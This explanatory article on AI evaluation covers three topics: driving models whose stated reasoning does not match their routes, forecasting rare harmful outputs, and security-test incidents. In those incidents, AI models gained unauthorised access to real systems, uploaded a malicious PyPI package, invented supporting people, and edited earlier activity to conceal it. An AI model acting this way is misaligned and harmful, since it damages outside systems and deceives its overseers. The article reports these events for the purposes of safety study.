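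Foutter and colleagues compared 200 responses from an existing driving model before and after reinforcement learning. The routes often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They then trained their own model with an extra reward for consistency, using a second network to judge whether the description of the scene, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the route fitted together. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all four fitted together in 61.4 per cent of cases, compared with 43.4 per cent for a model trained only to follow an expert driver's route. Their model's routes were about 4 per cent further from the expert's.

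The researchers also added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. The model trained only on routes wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist, then sped up. The consistent model did best overall, but its reasoning and route both responded properly to the hazard in only five of the 66 scenes (7.6 per cent). Each of the other models did so in about three, so the difference could easily be chance. The language model Gemini both supplied the labels for training the judge and scored the final results, so the improvement may partly reflect how Gemini rates consistency.

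Checking consistency can expose a false explanation, as it did with the cyclist. But Foutter and colleagues point out that a policy can write consistent reasoning and still compute its action some other way.

### Forecasting the rarest failures

A company might test a model on 1,000 requests and then receive millions a day. If none of the 1,000 produces a harmful answer, the zero-failure bound shows only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such requests do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to learn more from such tests by using the probabilities of the model's answers.

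They call the chance that a particular request produces the unwanted behaviour that request's *elicitation probability*. Two requests may both get a safe answer when tested once, even if one produces a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. Small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

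Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. It is a rough forecast of the worst request among n. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, a transformed version of p(n) follows a straight line:

−log(−log p(n)) = A + B log n

They fit A and B to the ten highest values in the test sample and extend the line. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in nine million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8, so making n ten times as large halves the logarithm. If this continues, the logarithm will be −4 for one request in 10,000 and −2 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 1.8 and 14 per cent. The 1,000 test requests would probably produce no harmful answers, but the extended line would still predict a request that elicits one about one time in seven.

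The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three standard distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution. They tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous information, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they went from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

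The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Since 72 per cent were within one order of magnitude, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. With only ten values to fit a line to, a different sample can give a different slope.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted answer were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 when no instruction in the sample had made that answer the more likely one. A model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do when acting freely.

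The method assumes that the rarest failures continue a pattern visible in the sample. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers a harmful answer, like the fault flag in the driving policy. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 98 per cent chance of missing the phrase, and nothing in the other requests would reveal it. The forecasts also assume that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests, but people may change their requests once they see what works. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

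### Four incidents with no concealment

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic found biased reasoning and recklessness, but reported that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions".

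Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, a belief that often appeared in their written reasoning. It now says it should not have relied on that reasoning. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1 per cent of its actions.

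Anthropic also tested Mythos 5's stated reason by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from that point. If the model acted because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the system was real should have made it hold back. When Anthropic inserted such evidence just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

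Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had written that its target was a real company but part of the exercise. The same kind of test supported this explanation. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate from about 69 to 23 per cent of runs. Reading the two transcripts would not have shown which model's stated reason could be used to predict its behaviour.

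The finding about concealment covers seven runs, because one of the four incidents consisted of four runs of the same test. Anthropic studied the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth than the others. The seven runs involved four different models, and only one was by Mythos 5. Even if all seven had been independent random draws from a single policy, the absence of concealment would be compatible with concealment in up to 35 per cent of such runs, at 95 per cent confidence.

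A single run can also be unrepresentative of how a model usually behaves. In one incident, an internal research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off only 5.5 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the original transcript might have concluded that the model reliably stops when it recognises a real target.

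There is direct evidence that the finding does not extend to Mythos 5 in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in July 2026 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one run, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to support the request. When someone publicly challenged the request, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic explicitly left this incident out of its assessment, so the two reports do not contradict each other. No person took part in the conversations in Anthropic's runs, and the models may never have faced a challenge that gave them a reason to cover anything up.

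AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns against overlooking the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, is more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers. The testers' choices made these situations much more common than they would be in ordinary use, but if a model conceals its actions in one of them, nobody can claim that it never does.

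Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four incidents. This evidence is much broader, but the search began by looking for signs of internet access rather than for concealment in general. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since built one, in which an automated tester tries to provoke harmful actions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models did this only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so these runs can't show whether the newer models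 would hold back from harming a real target that they had mistaken for a simulation.
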